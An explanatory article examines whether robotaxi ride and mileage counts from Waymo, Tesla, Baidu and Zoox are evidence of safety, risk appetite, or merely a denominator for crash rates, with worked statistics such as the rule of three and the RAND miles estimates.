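# Deployment volume as evidence of safety in autonomous systems

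## What is counted when autonomous systems operate in public

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. The most familiar ones on public roads are robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Its competitors include Tesla's Robotaxi and Amazon's Zoox, and Baidu runs a comparable service in China called Apollo Go. Operators regularly announce how many rides they give or how many miles their cars have driven, much as chatbot makers announce weekly users. These figures measure deployment volume, the amount of use a system gets in the real world, whether counted in rides, miles, users, conversations or tasks.

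Operators often mention volume and safety together. In *Accelerating our global growth*, its February 2026 announcement of a $16 billion investment round, Waymo credited its safety record with having "fueled a year of extraordinary growth". Whether that growth is in turn evidence of safety depends on what the growth reflects.

A system has safety maturity to the extent that its risk is low, people know with confidence that it is low, and the organisation running it keeps it low as software, vehicles and roads change. A new system could be very safe on its first day in service and still be immature, because nobody would yet have good grounds for saying it was safe. Risk appetite is the amount of possible harm and uncertainty an operator is willing to accept in order to expand. It describes the company's decisions, however good or bad the car is.

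In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from state data that Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026. A company might reach that volume because its cars seldom crash and it has the measurements to prove it. It might also do so with cars that crash more often, or whose crash rate it does not really know, by accepting more injuries, lawsuits and uncertainty. Knowing what the figure counts helps in judging how far it indicates a mature system and how far it indicates only a company willing to take risks.

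### Counts and rates

Suppose an operator's cars drive 1 million miles and have 10 crashes in their first year, then drive 4 million miles and have 20 crashes in their second. The number of crashes has doubled, but the crash rate has halved, from 10 per million miles to 5 per million.

The miles in this example are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm could occur. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. On its safety data page, Waymo asks readers to judge it by rates because a growing fleet will have more collisions even while each mile gets safer. The request is fair, and deployment volume is useful at least as the denominator needed to calculate those rates.

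A collision rate depends on how both collisions and miles are counted. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services, counts any contact as a collision, however minor. Police records of human crashes mostly start at a higher threshold of damage. Two operators with identical cars could publish very different rates if one counted every scraped bumper and the other counted only crashes with injuries, or if they counted different miles.

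### Rides, miles and conditions

A paid ride is a trip of any length that a customer pays for. It is the natural unit of a taxi business, and executives quote it to investors. Passenger miles are the miles a car drives with a customer aboard. Driverless miles are all the miles the automated system drives with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle. Waymo calls these "rider-only" miles, which is slightly misleading because they include the miles an empty car drives to a pick-up.

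During supervised miles, the system drives while a person in the vehicle watches and can step in, so a clean record may be partly due to that person. Test drivers' interventions are called disengagements and have their own literature. A company that announces "autonomous miles" without further description could mean driverless miles, supervised miles or the two added together.

Miles also differ in difficulty. A system's operating domain is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and hours its developer designed it for, and it can grow or shrink within months. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and, as Hubbard notes, resumed at the end of July. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting site, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's freeway driving on November 11, and by November 17 Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.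 A million miles driven in August therefore cover a different mix of roads than a million driven in late November.

Crash rates vary a good deal even among ordinary city streets. In the police data that Waymo uses for comparison, corrected for unreported crashes, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An operator that moved its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix might see its crash rate fall even if their driving had not improved.

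Assessing an automated system's crash rate requires a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers under comparable conditions. Waymo builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the cities where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do by this benchmark.

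A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Crash rates can be part of the evidence, but a developer has to make the argument before the cars have driven the miles that would produce those rates. Waymo describes its public crash data as retrospective validation and says it judges whether its system is ready by the methods in its safety case. The term is also used more loosely. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana says, "Consumers are adopting it, the safety case is being made". She seems to mean that the public is coming to accept the cars, which is a claim about popularity.

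### The scale of current services

Waymo announced 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that it passed 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. This was a tenfold rise in under two years. The official number has hardly changed since. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls, and that a spokesperson still cited "over half a million" trips a week on November 17. In February, Mawakana had set a target of more than 1 million a week by the end of the year.

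The flat headline figure probably hides some growth. Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November, and its fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488 in November. FutureSearch, which took the November fleet count from Waymo's recall filings, infers that the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week and thinks one million is very unlikely. Waymo is guarded about where its cars are, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates for September, which range from more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles to a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver.

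The best figure for cumulative exposure is Waymo's own total of 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Phoenix contributed 92.1 million, the San Francisco Bay Area 82.4 million, Los Angeles 67.1 million, Austin 21.1 million and Atlanta 8.6 million. These five areas account for the entire total, although Waymo was operating in ten markets by March. The total therefore appears to exclude miles from the newer cities, where the system has the least experience.

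Baidu's figures are harder to interpret. China Daily reported 3.1 million fully driverless Apollo Go rides for the third quarter of 2025, or nearly 240,000 a week, and 17 million rides of all kinds since the service began. For the third quarter of 2026, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) gives distance instead: about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) in the quarter and more than 390 million (242 million miles) in total by the end of October. The total looks close to Waymo's, but it does not separate driverless kilometres from supervised ones. Apollo Go's 30 cities range from places where Baidu is only testing, such as London, to places with a full driverless service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

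The same article reports that Apollo Go stopped taking commercial orders across Wuhan, long Baidu's showcase, after several cars broke down in service at the end of March 2026. Service has since resumed only in part. The figure of 390 million kilometres does not show this suspension, because a cumulative total cannot fall.

Tesla's mileage figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear what the adjectives attached to them mean. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that the company cited more than 380,000 "unsupervised" miles in July 2026, but it is unclear what makes an incident "notable". Six weeks later, Dow (2026) reported a larger total in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed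 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the new total included supervised rides or testing from before the paid service began.

Between July and September, Tesla added roughly 100,000 unsupervised miles a week. To reach 10 million on the same definition by December, it would have needed about 700,000 a week. That growth is conceivable. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported in late October that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationwide, even though Tesla had passed it in Austin for one week. A seventh of Waymo's weekly mileage this autumn would be between 550,000 and 850,000 miles. But Tesla gave no details, and an unannounced switch from counting unsupervised miles to counting all automated miles would produce the same jump.

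Levin reported in March that Zoox was expanding its pilot areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco and preparing to test in Austin and Miami, but gave no figures for the company.

| Operator | Latest figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, rides | Over 500,000 paid rides a week, November 2026 (FutureSearch) | The actual number above that floor |
| Waymo, miles | 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Waymo) | Miles in the newer cities |
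| Apollo Go | Over 390 million autonomous km by October 31, 2026 (杨) | The driverless share |
| Tesla | 10 million "autonomous" miles, December 2, 2026 (Kothari) | Whether supervised miles count |
| Zoox | Pilot areas in two cities, March 2026 (Levin) | Rides and miles |

### Why rides are a poor measure of exposure

California requires Waymo to report rides, miles and collisions together, so the three can be seen to diverge there. The third-quarter figures below come from Hubbard's analysis, as do the second-quarter figures for trip length, empty share and collisions. The other second-quarter figures are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

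| Waymo in California, 2026 | April to June | July to September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million | −3% |
| Average trip with a passenger | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles | +8% |
| All miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million | +18% |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% | +6.8 points |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 | −31% |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 | −41% |
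| Collisions per million rides | 69 | 49 | −29% |

Waymo's presence on Californian roads grew over the summer. Its cars drove 5 million more miles, even though they gave slightly fewer rides. Most of the difference came from driving without passengers, and a small part came from longer trips. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including a fleet that grew faster than demand in a weak July and August and preparation for service in new areas, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

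An empty car is as dangerous to cyclists and pedestrians as a full one, so all driverless miles are a reasonable denominator for the risk to everyone except customers. For the risk to customers, passenger miles are a reasonable denominator. Rides suit neither purpose well. Waymo's need for remote assistance also tracked miles rather than rides. Its staff helped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, and the rate was 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, although rides and miles had moved in opposite directions.

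An operator could lower its crash rate per mile by adding many easy, empty miles, so Hubbard also divides collisions by rides. Collisions per ride fell by about 29%, so empty driving cannot explain the whole improvement, but the choice of denominator still changes the result by a dozen percentage points.

The figure of 51,000 rides a day is for September, Waymo's busiest month ever in the state. The average for the whole quarter is about 44,000.

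Miles driven per ride also changed, from about 6.7 in the spring to about 8.2 in the summer for Waymo's cars in California. At those ratios, 50,000 rides a day would mean about 335,000 to 410,000 miles of driving. An operator driving 400,000 miles a day would have about three injury crashes a week at a rate of one per million miles, and about eleven a week at four per million, which is slightly above Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. If it tolerated the crashes, it could provide 50,000 rides a day at either rate.

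## Three answers: a sign of safety, a sign of risk appetite, or only a denominator

Waymo's executives present the company's growth as a sign that its cars work and are safe. Some critics of the industry see the same growth as a measure of how much risk a company and its investors will tolerate. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, treats miles driven as only the denominator needed to calculate a crash rate. He considers a good crash rate one of several conditions an acceptable car has to meet. These camps overlap, since Koopman also criticises how companies expand, and Waymo's technical documentation is much closer to his position than its executives' interviews are.

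### Volume as evidence of safety

"It is imperative that we scale," Mawakana told a TechCrunch conference in October 2025. She was talking about becoming profitable, but *Waymo's co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (O'Kane, 2025) reports that she also believes Waymo can make roads safer by reaching that scale. Her belief is a prediction about the effect of more driving, so the claim that past driving is evidence of safety needs other support, most obviously the size of the sample.

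Waymo argues that its 271.3 million driverless miles can be meaningful evidence even though Americans drive trillions of miles a year. It says almost all the uncertainty in comparing two rates comes from the smaller sample, so the result depends on how far its own cars have driven and how large the difference is. In its worked example, the cars had 34 crashes with airbag deployments in 71.1 million miles, compared with about 117 expected at the human benchmark rate. That difference would be statistically significant even if the human rate came from only 10 million miles of driving. Over its full mileage, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

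The evidence in this argument is the low crash rate, and the mileage is a reason to trust that rate. An operator that drove 271 million miles but published no crash figures could not make this argument.

In a New York Times op-ed of December 2025, quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the surgeon and venture capital investor Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's sample to a clinical trial that researchers end early because the treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". More than 39,000 Americans had died in motor vehicle crashes in the previous year, and Slotkin saw "a public health imperative to quickly expand the adoption of autonomous vehicles". Waymo makes a related argument from a RAND Corporation study, which modelled the choice between deploying a system slightly better than human drivers now and waiting years for a much better one,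 and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. The LessWrong post *advancements in self driving cars* reluctantly accepts that regulators may ask Waymo to plan for every conceivable emergency, but warns that this "will in expectation cost lives".

Schneier presents Slotkin's argument alongside one from *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, a book on automated driving. One of its authors argues that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as autonomous vehicles have, "it would surely have been halted". This objection is weak because the people who monitor a trial compare deaths among patients who get the drug with deaths among those who do not. For autonomous vehicles, the comparison group is human drivers, who kill people every day.

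Slotkin's analogy has other problems. A trial normally stops early under a rule that its designers wrote in advance, often on the advice of an independent committee, and the drug stays the same throughout. Waymo collects its own data, chooses its own roads and keeps changing the product. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, notes in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that today's car may differ from the one that drove many of the recorded miles. Slotkin also generalizes from one company to a whole technology. The op-ed makes that step conditional, as quoted in *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*: "If Waymo's results are indicative of the broader future of autonomous vehicles". Koopman doubts the condition, writing that Waymo's claims are overstated and "even if true do not apply to other companies".

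Another argument for treating volume as evidence doesn't rely on crash data. A robotaxi service has to get past regulators, insurers, courts and customers, and a dangerous one should fail somewhere along the way. Mawakana comes close to this argument in Claims Journal, which reports that she attributes Waymo's $16 billion of new funding to its success in "demonstrating" that the technology works. Waymo needed approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to extend its driverless area in November 2025, and CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* notes that it then needed approval from the Public Utilities Commission to serve San Diego. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo's cars generated 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers do. Insurers lose money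 when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to get such numbers right.

The DMV's freeway ban of November 2026 is a good test of the argument. The agency called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" after several cars drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV therefore acted before anyone was hurt, against a company with an excellent published crash record, which makes its continued approval of Waymo on city streets somewhat more reassuring.

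The months before the ban are less reassuring. The DMV had already restricted Waymo's freeway driving in May over similar incidents. Waymo made corrections and resumed freeway rides in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones, so for more than three months customers rode on freeways in cars that still had the fault. A service's survival is evidence about faults that gatekeepers have had time to notice, but much weaker evidence about recent ones. Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*, reports that the restrictions will stay until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

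Defenders of rapid growth also argue that operation reveals faults, which the company can then fix. A large fleet will regularly meet rare situations that may never come up in a small trial, and the company can then correct every car at once, while human drivers mostly have to learn one at a time. In Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, a Waymo spokesperson describes the company's two recalls of November 19, one of them over closed freeway lanes, as "standard steps" in refining the technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments".

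There is plenty of evidence that deployment exposes faults, but less that the faults then get fixed. According to Wilkins, at least eight Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped buses, and in January federal investigators announced that they were looking into a series of these incidents in Austin. Mawakana said in February that a software release had "already addressed this situation", but added that it was not a total fix because each encounter with a bus is different.

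Updates can also introduce faults. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might have caused the school-bus problem. Waymo did not address that possibility directly, though its director of safety research, Trent Victor, said the company rigorously tests every major update. To show that operating a fleet makes it safer, a company would have to report how often each fault recurs after the fix and how many new faults the fix introduces.

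### Volume as evidence of risk appetite

The argument from gatekeepers works only if dangerous operators reach high volumes less often than safe ones do. A likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of an observation if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose eight in ten safe operators would eventually reach 50,000 rides a day, but only two in ten dangerous ones would. The ratio is then four, so someone who began with even odds that an operator was safe should move to four to one in favor after seeing it reach that volume. If dangerous operators would reach it just as often as safe ones, the ratio is one, and the ride count should not change anyone's mind about safety.

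People who read volume as a sign of risk appetite think the ratio is close to one, at least for now. An operator grows by buying cars, renting depots and opening cities, and it can do this without improving its software. Claims Journal reports that Alphabet supplied $13 billion of Waymo's $16 billion funding round, and Waymo says it can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides there within months. A funder with enough money to wait for profits can presumably also pay many damages claims.

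The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* (2026) makes the case from the companies' behaviour. Waymo opened its Dallas service to the public, Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas and Tesla added service areas. Around the same time, Waymo recalled about 3,900 cars over problems in construction zones, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), documented a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with first responders. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities meeting situations "they have no script to handle". Such problems would probably slow companies that waited for solutions before they grew.

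Waymo slowed down in one respect by taking its cars off freeways, but it kept expanding in cities. An operator can reasonably hold that a fault on one kind of road is no reason to stop on another. The timing shows that Waymo was willing to expand before it had fixed known faults, but it doesn't show whether that was reckless.

Tesla is harder to defend. Tech Brew reported in early 2026 that its robotaxis had been in 14 crashes since the service began the previous summer. Using a figure of roughly 800,000 miles driven, the news site Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The comparison is rough, because the crashes included two in which a Tesla reversed into something at 1 or 2 mph, and human drivers seldom report such bumps. But Tesla's executives planned to enter seven new areas during the year without waiting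 for a better comparison.

Yet the small size of Tesla's robotaxi service also counts against the idea that volume reflects only risk appetite and money. Tesla builds more than a million cars a year and its chief executive wants robotaxis everywhere, but in October it was driving about a seventh of Waymo's weekly mileage. Something else was holding it back, plausibly a lack of technical readiness or the fear of a serious crash.

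Koopman writes in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that a growing operator with about 100 cars starts to have trouble with events that do not come up every mile, such as wet concrete, towed vehicles and utility poles in the middle of a street. A company that was paying attention might conclude that it needed more humility. Or it might "charge ahead while trying to deflect attention away from the embarrassments", until a high-profile accident puts it out of business. Koopman agrees with the optimists that something eventually stops a careless operator, but disagrees about how large the company gets first and how many people it hurts.

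Cummings has a different complaint, about the remote staff who help robotaxis in difficulty. A company could support a growing fleet partly by hiring more of them. In a post quoted in Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Cummings wrote that a company that calls its car safe should also give information on "the nature of human babysitting". Waymo answered that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had audited its remote assistance and found that it met industry standards. Such an audit can show that the staff work properly, but Cummings was asking how much of the safety record depends on them.

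Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argues more broadly that the companies and their admirers have declared victory too soon. In January 2026, when Waymo had published results for 127 million miles, Zipper wrote that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than a comparable human one. This seems too sceptical about Waymo's injury crashes, given how much their rate differs from human drivers'. It is correct about deaths, and Waymo's Victor agreed, telling Zipper that the company did not yet have enough mileage to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

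That admission may be the best evidence for the risk-appetite reading. Risk appetite covers uncertainty as well as harm, and Waymo reached half a million rides a week before anybody could know its fatality rate. It had little choice, since measuring a fatality rate on public roads requires driving on them. Accepting the uncertainty may well have been reasonable, but the ride count still partly reflects a decision about how much of it to accept. Reimer thinks the standard should rise with the volume: "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

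### Volume as a denominator

Joseph Young, a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, explained to Zipper why discussion of robotaxi safety is nearly all about Waymo. The company has "enough deployment to study" and publishes the mileage that researchers need. Young said Tesla and Zoox had not released enough data to support any conclusion. On this view, a large deployment volume makes it possible to measure safety, whether the results are good or bad.

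Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that even a good measurement is only a start. In one hypothetical, every car in the United States becomes autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, each killed by a speeding robotaxi that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, even though the average had improved enormously. Koopman stresses that this is not a forecast. The example shows that an average leaves out who gets hurt and how.

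Koopman calls such concentrations "risk hot spots", meaning patterns of incidents with a common feature. The incidents might involve the same group of victims, such as construction workers, the same weakness, such as driving into flood water, or violations of the same traffic law. A hot spot matters even if nobody has been injured yet, and Koopman counts blocking a fire engine as a safety incident in itself.

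Koopman thinks a single score cannot deal with this, because any formula that adds up different harms lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. An operator could offset running red lights by saving a passenger's life. Koopman instead uses the economist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all. A car that fails one threshold is unacceptable however far it exceeds the others, but nobody should hold a car back for being imperfect once it meets them all.

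Koopman offers eight example constraints. The last column below sets out what a count of miles could contribute to checking each.

| Constraint | What Koopman asks of the vehicles | What mileage contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more statistical harm than comparable human-driven vehicles | The denominator |
| Defensive driving | Avoid crashes as well as a competent commercial driver would | Little; someone has to review crashes one by one |
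| No risk transfer | No substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users | A denominator, if the operator breaks down harm by group |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall | More chances to find defects, but no proof of repair |
| Road rules | Obey them except where a reasonable driver would not | A denominator, if someone records violations |
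| Non-negligence | No behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence | Little; good miles do not cancel such behaviour |
| Industry standards | Conform to safety and security standards | Nothing |
| Net transport risk | No increase in overall harm through extra driving or lost public transport | Extra miles may themselves be the problem |

Waymo's published figures look good on the third constraint. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so these broad groups show no sign that its cars have shifted danger onto people outside the cars. The freeway incidents, however, form a hot spot almost exactly as Koopman defines it. Waymo's main safety comparison could not have revealed them, because it covers only surface streets and the latest incidents injured nobody. Planetizen's *Waymos are off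 of highways — again. But why?* (2026) relays The Verge's observation that the industry had long expected freeways to be the easy part.

The eighth constraint is that more driving can mean more crashes, even if each mile is safer. Zipper gives an example in which robotaxis are 20% safer per mile but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo answers that its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before the net effect was harmful. This understates Waymo's case, because at a fifth of the human crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Zipper's worry applies mainly to operators that are only slightly safer than human drivers, and to passengers who would otherwise have taken a train or a bus, which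 are much safer than cars.

Waymo describes fewer crashes as a benefit on its safety page, but it does not claim that its crash comparison settles whether its cars are safe enough. It addresses that question through its safety case and a safety framework. Before each release, it uses the framework to test the candidate against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and how the company operates it.

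Waymo does draw one conclusion about the future from its record. Good results after a release give it confidence in the process that approved the release, and so in getting similar results from that process in new areas. This is a more careful version of the argument from a large sample, because it treats past miles as evidence about Waymo's judgement, which may carry over to a new city even if the old crash rate does not. Failures therefore count against the process too. Waymo returned its cars to freeways in July and changed their software in November, and the cars mishandled closed lanes after each decision.

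Koopman and Waymo still disagree about what a safety case should prove. The top-level goal of Waymo's safety case is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is one item on Koopman's list. Koopman thinks this is not enough on its own and gives the example of a city where every car drives as well as an 18-year-old. A regulator might find no specific defect to order repaired, yet the streets could be more dangerous than before, because most drivers today are older and safer. Only a comparison of crash rates would reveal the problem, and calculating those rates requires mileage data.

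### Where the answers part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as how many miles an operator needs before anyone can rely on its crash rate. Waymo and its critics agree that the number differs between injuries and deaths, and Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison with human drivers will take around 2 billion miles.

The quality of the crash records also matters. Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity transportation centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he did not have enough information to judge Waymo, partly because the company controls what it releases. Waymo points to the crash and location data that anyone can download from its site. If the counts are incomplete or the human benchmark is unfair, more miles will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

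People also disagree about whether a driving record still holds after a software update, on a new kind of road or with a much larger fleet. Koopman would have companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, which could leave only a few weeks of relevant driving out of hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that splitting them would weaken the statistics.

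What a ride count shows about safety also depends on whether an unsafe operator can grow as fast as a safe one. If regulators, insurers and customers reliably hold dangerous services back, even a ride count alone is some evidence of safety. But if they act late, the count may show only that an operator had enough money and has not yet had its worst accident.

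## How many miles it takes to show a given level of safety

Two fleets of identical cars could drive the same distance on the same streets and still have different numbers of crashes, because crashes depend partly on luck. Luck matters most when there are few crashes. An operator with two crashes could easily have had none or five, while one with 2,000 would have been unlikely to have fewer than 1,900.

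Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, as Waymo does in its own comparisons. This distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. Neither condition holds exactly for a fleet whose software and roads keep changing, but the model gives a good idea of the most a given number of miles can show.

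### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has a true rate of λ crashes per mile and drives n miles. It will have λn crashes on average, and the probability that it has exactly k of them is

e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

For k = 0 this reduces to e^(−λn). A fleet that averages one crash over some distance therefore has a 37% chance of covering it without any, and a fleet that averages three has only a 5% chance. If a fleet has driven n miles without a crash, either its true average over that distance is below three or it has had luck that comes up less than one time in twenty. Dividing by n gives the rule of three, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the crash rate after n miles without a crash. The exact value in place of 3 is −ln 0.05, or about 2.996.

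The 95% means that a fleet with a rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the probability that the fleet's rate is below 3/n.

In July 2026, Tesla cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents. The rule gives an upper bound of 7.9 incidents per million miles for that distance. Even if "notable" covered every injury crash, this would be more than twice the 3.25 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo gives for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla also operates. An average Austin driver would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so Tesla's record is consistent with either ordinary or very good driving.

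Meeting a regulator's mileage threshold is even weaker evidence of safety. California now requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can get a driverless permit for an ordinary car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Driving those miles without a crash puts an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles on the car's crash rate. The requirement may keep out cars that are plainly unready, but it cannot show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

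### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, is the best-known use of this arithmetic. It calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

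This is the easiest version of the problem, because we assume a perfect record and test only whether the cars are no worse than people. Estimating the actual death rate takes many more miles. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks with the square root of the count, so getting within 20% of the true rate at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

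Kalra and Paddock also considered a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human one. After about 5 billion miles, it would have only a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% below the human one, it would take 215 billion miles, because the required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference.

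| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

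The study concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Its assumptions about fleets are out of date. Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week in late November, and at that rate it would cover 275 million miles in about 46 weeks. But Kalra and Paddock were mainly concerned with proving safety before the public could ride, and nobody has found a way to drive hundreds of millions of miles before launch.

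*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes in self-driving cars from becoming fatal, so a car that crashes less should also kill fewer people. By this measure, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough.

The suggestion works only if the share of crashes that cause serious harm stays about the same, and for Waymo it apparently has not. Its published percentages imply that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same mileage, 58 of them (nearly 6%) serious or fatal. Waymo had about 183, three of them (less than 2%) serious or fatal. The benchmarks add unreported crashes to the injury total but not to the serious or fatal total, which lowers the human share, so treating both alike would widen the gap.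 The shift is in Waymo's favour, but another company's cars might have fewer minor crashes and just as many serious ones.

### What one or two events change

A fleet that has had an event needs more miles to show the same level of safety. The upper bound on the expected number of events is the average at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no more events than the fleet had. That average is 4.74 for one event and 6.30 for two. An operator with one death on its record would therefore need 435 million miles to show that its rate was no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and an operator with two would need 578 million.

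A single accident can sharply change the accident rate of an aircraft that has made few flights. Air France and British Airways had flown Concorde, the supersonic airliner, for 24 years without a passenger death when one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. The two airlines had made roughly 80,000 Concorde flights, which is very few for an airliner, so the crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to about 12.5 per million flights. Large Western jets typically had around one per million or fewer at the time.

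The upper bound on Concorde's crash rate rose much less, from about 37 per million flights before the crash to 59 after it. The clean record had not ruled out a rate dozens of times worse than that of ordinary jets. Concorde returned to service with modifications in late 2001 and retired in 2003, after far too few flights to show statistically whether the changes had worked. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives more than 62 million flights for the Airbus A320 series, so one more crash would hardly change its rate.

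### Serious injuries and deaths in Waymo's record

Waymo's cars have had only three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that count is very informative because the human benchmark predicts 58. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer such crashes would be less than one in a billion billion. The 95% upper bound for three events is 7.75, which is only 13% of 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, though a badly constructed benchmark could.

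A big difference shows up early because detecting it doesn't require a precise estimate. Whether Waymo's true average over this distance is two crashes or six, it is well below the 58 expected of human drivers. A company whose cars crashed 20% less often than human drivers would average about 46 such crashes over the same distance, and luck alone could easily produce a gap of 12.

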